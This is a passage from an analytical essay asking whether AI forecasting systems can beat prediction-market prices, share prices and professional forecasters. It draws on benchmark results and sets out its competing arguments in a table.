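ForecastBench can be used to check this because some of its questions come from prediction markets and show the forecaster the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, covers all 527 forecasters on the site. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were an AI system and the median superforecaster. These kinds of forecaster are nearly tied in FutureEval,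 and both seem to have difficulty improving on a market price.

Some start-up founders told Astral Codex Ten that their systems beat the stock market or Kalshi, a prediction market. They may be right, especially where few informed people trade, but they are selling those systems. In public research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai found no general AI method shown to earn lasting alpha after costs.

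GARCH, HAR and credit scorecards were hard to improve on for decades, even though competition does not remove the patterns they use. Their record is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view than the failure to predict share prices. But boosted trees beat the standard methods by over 20% at forecasting Walmart's sales, so the room for improvement varies widely between subjects even without competition.

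The two arguments therefore apply to different claims.

| Claim about AI | If most of the future is noise | If prices absorb forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It can pick shares that earn alpha from public information | Any edge will be small | The edge will shrink as others use similar models |
| It can beat prediction-market prices | Any edge will be small | It will be hard wherever many informed people trade |
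| It can forecast elections and wars better than trained teams | A large lead is unlikely if those teams are already near the limit | The failure to beat share prices says little |
| It can forecast volatility or defaults better than simple formulas | Gains will usually be modest | The argument applies only to someone trading on the forecast |

The third claim, made by Narayanan and Kapoor, depends on how close skilled people already are to the limit. Financial data can't settle that, but later rounds of FutureEval might. If the best bots stay level with professionals for several more seasons while language models keep improving at other tasks, both are probably near the limit. If the bots pull ahead by 10 or 20 points, the professionals were missing things they could have learned from the evidence.
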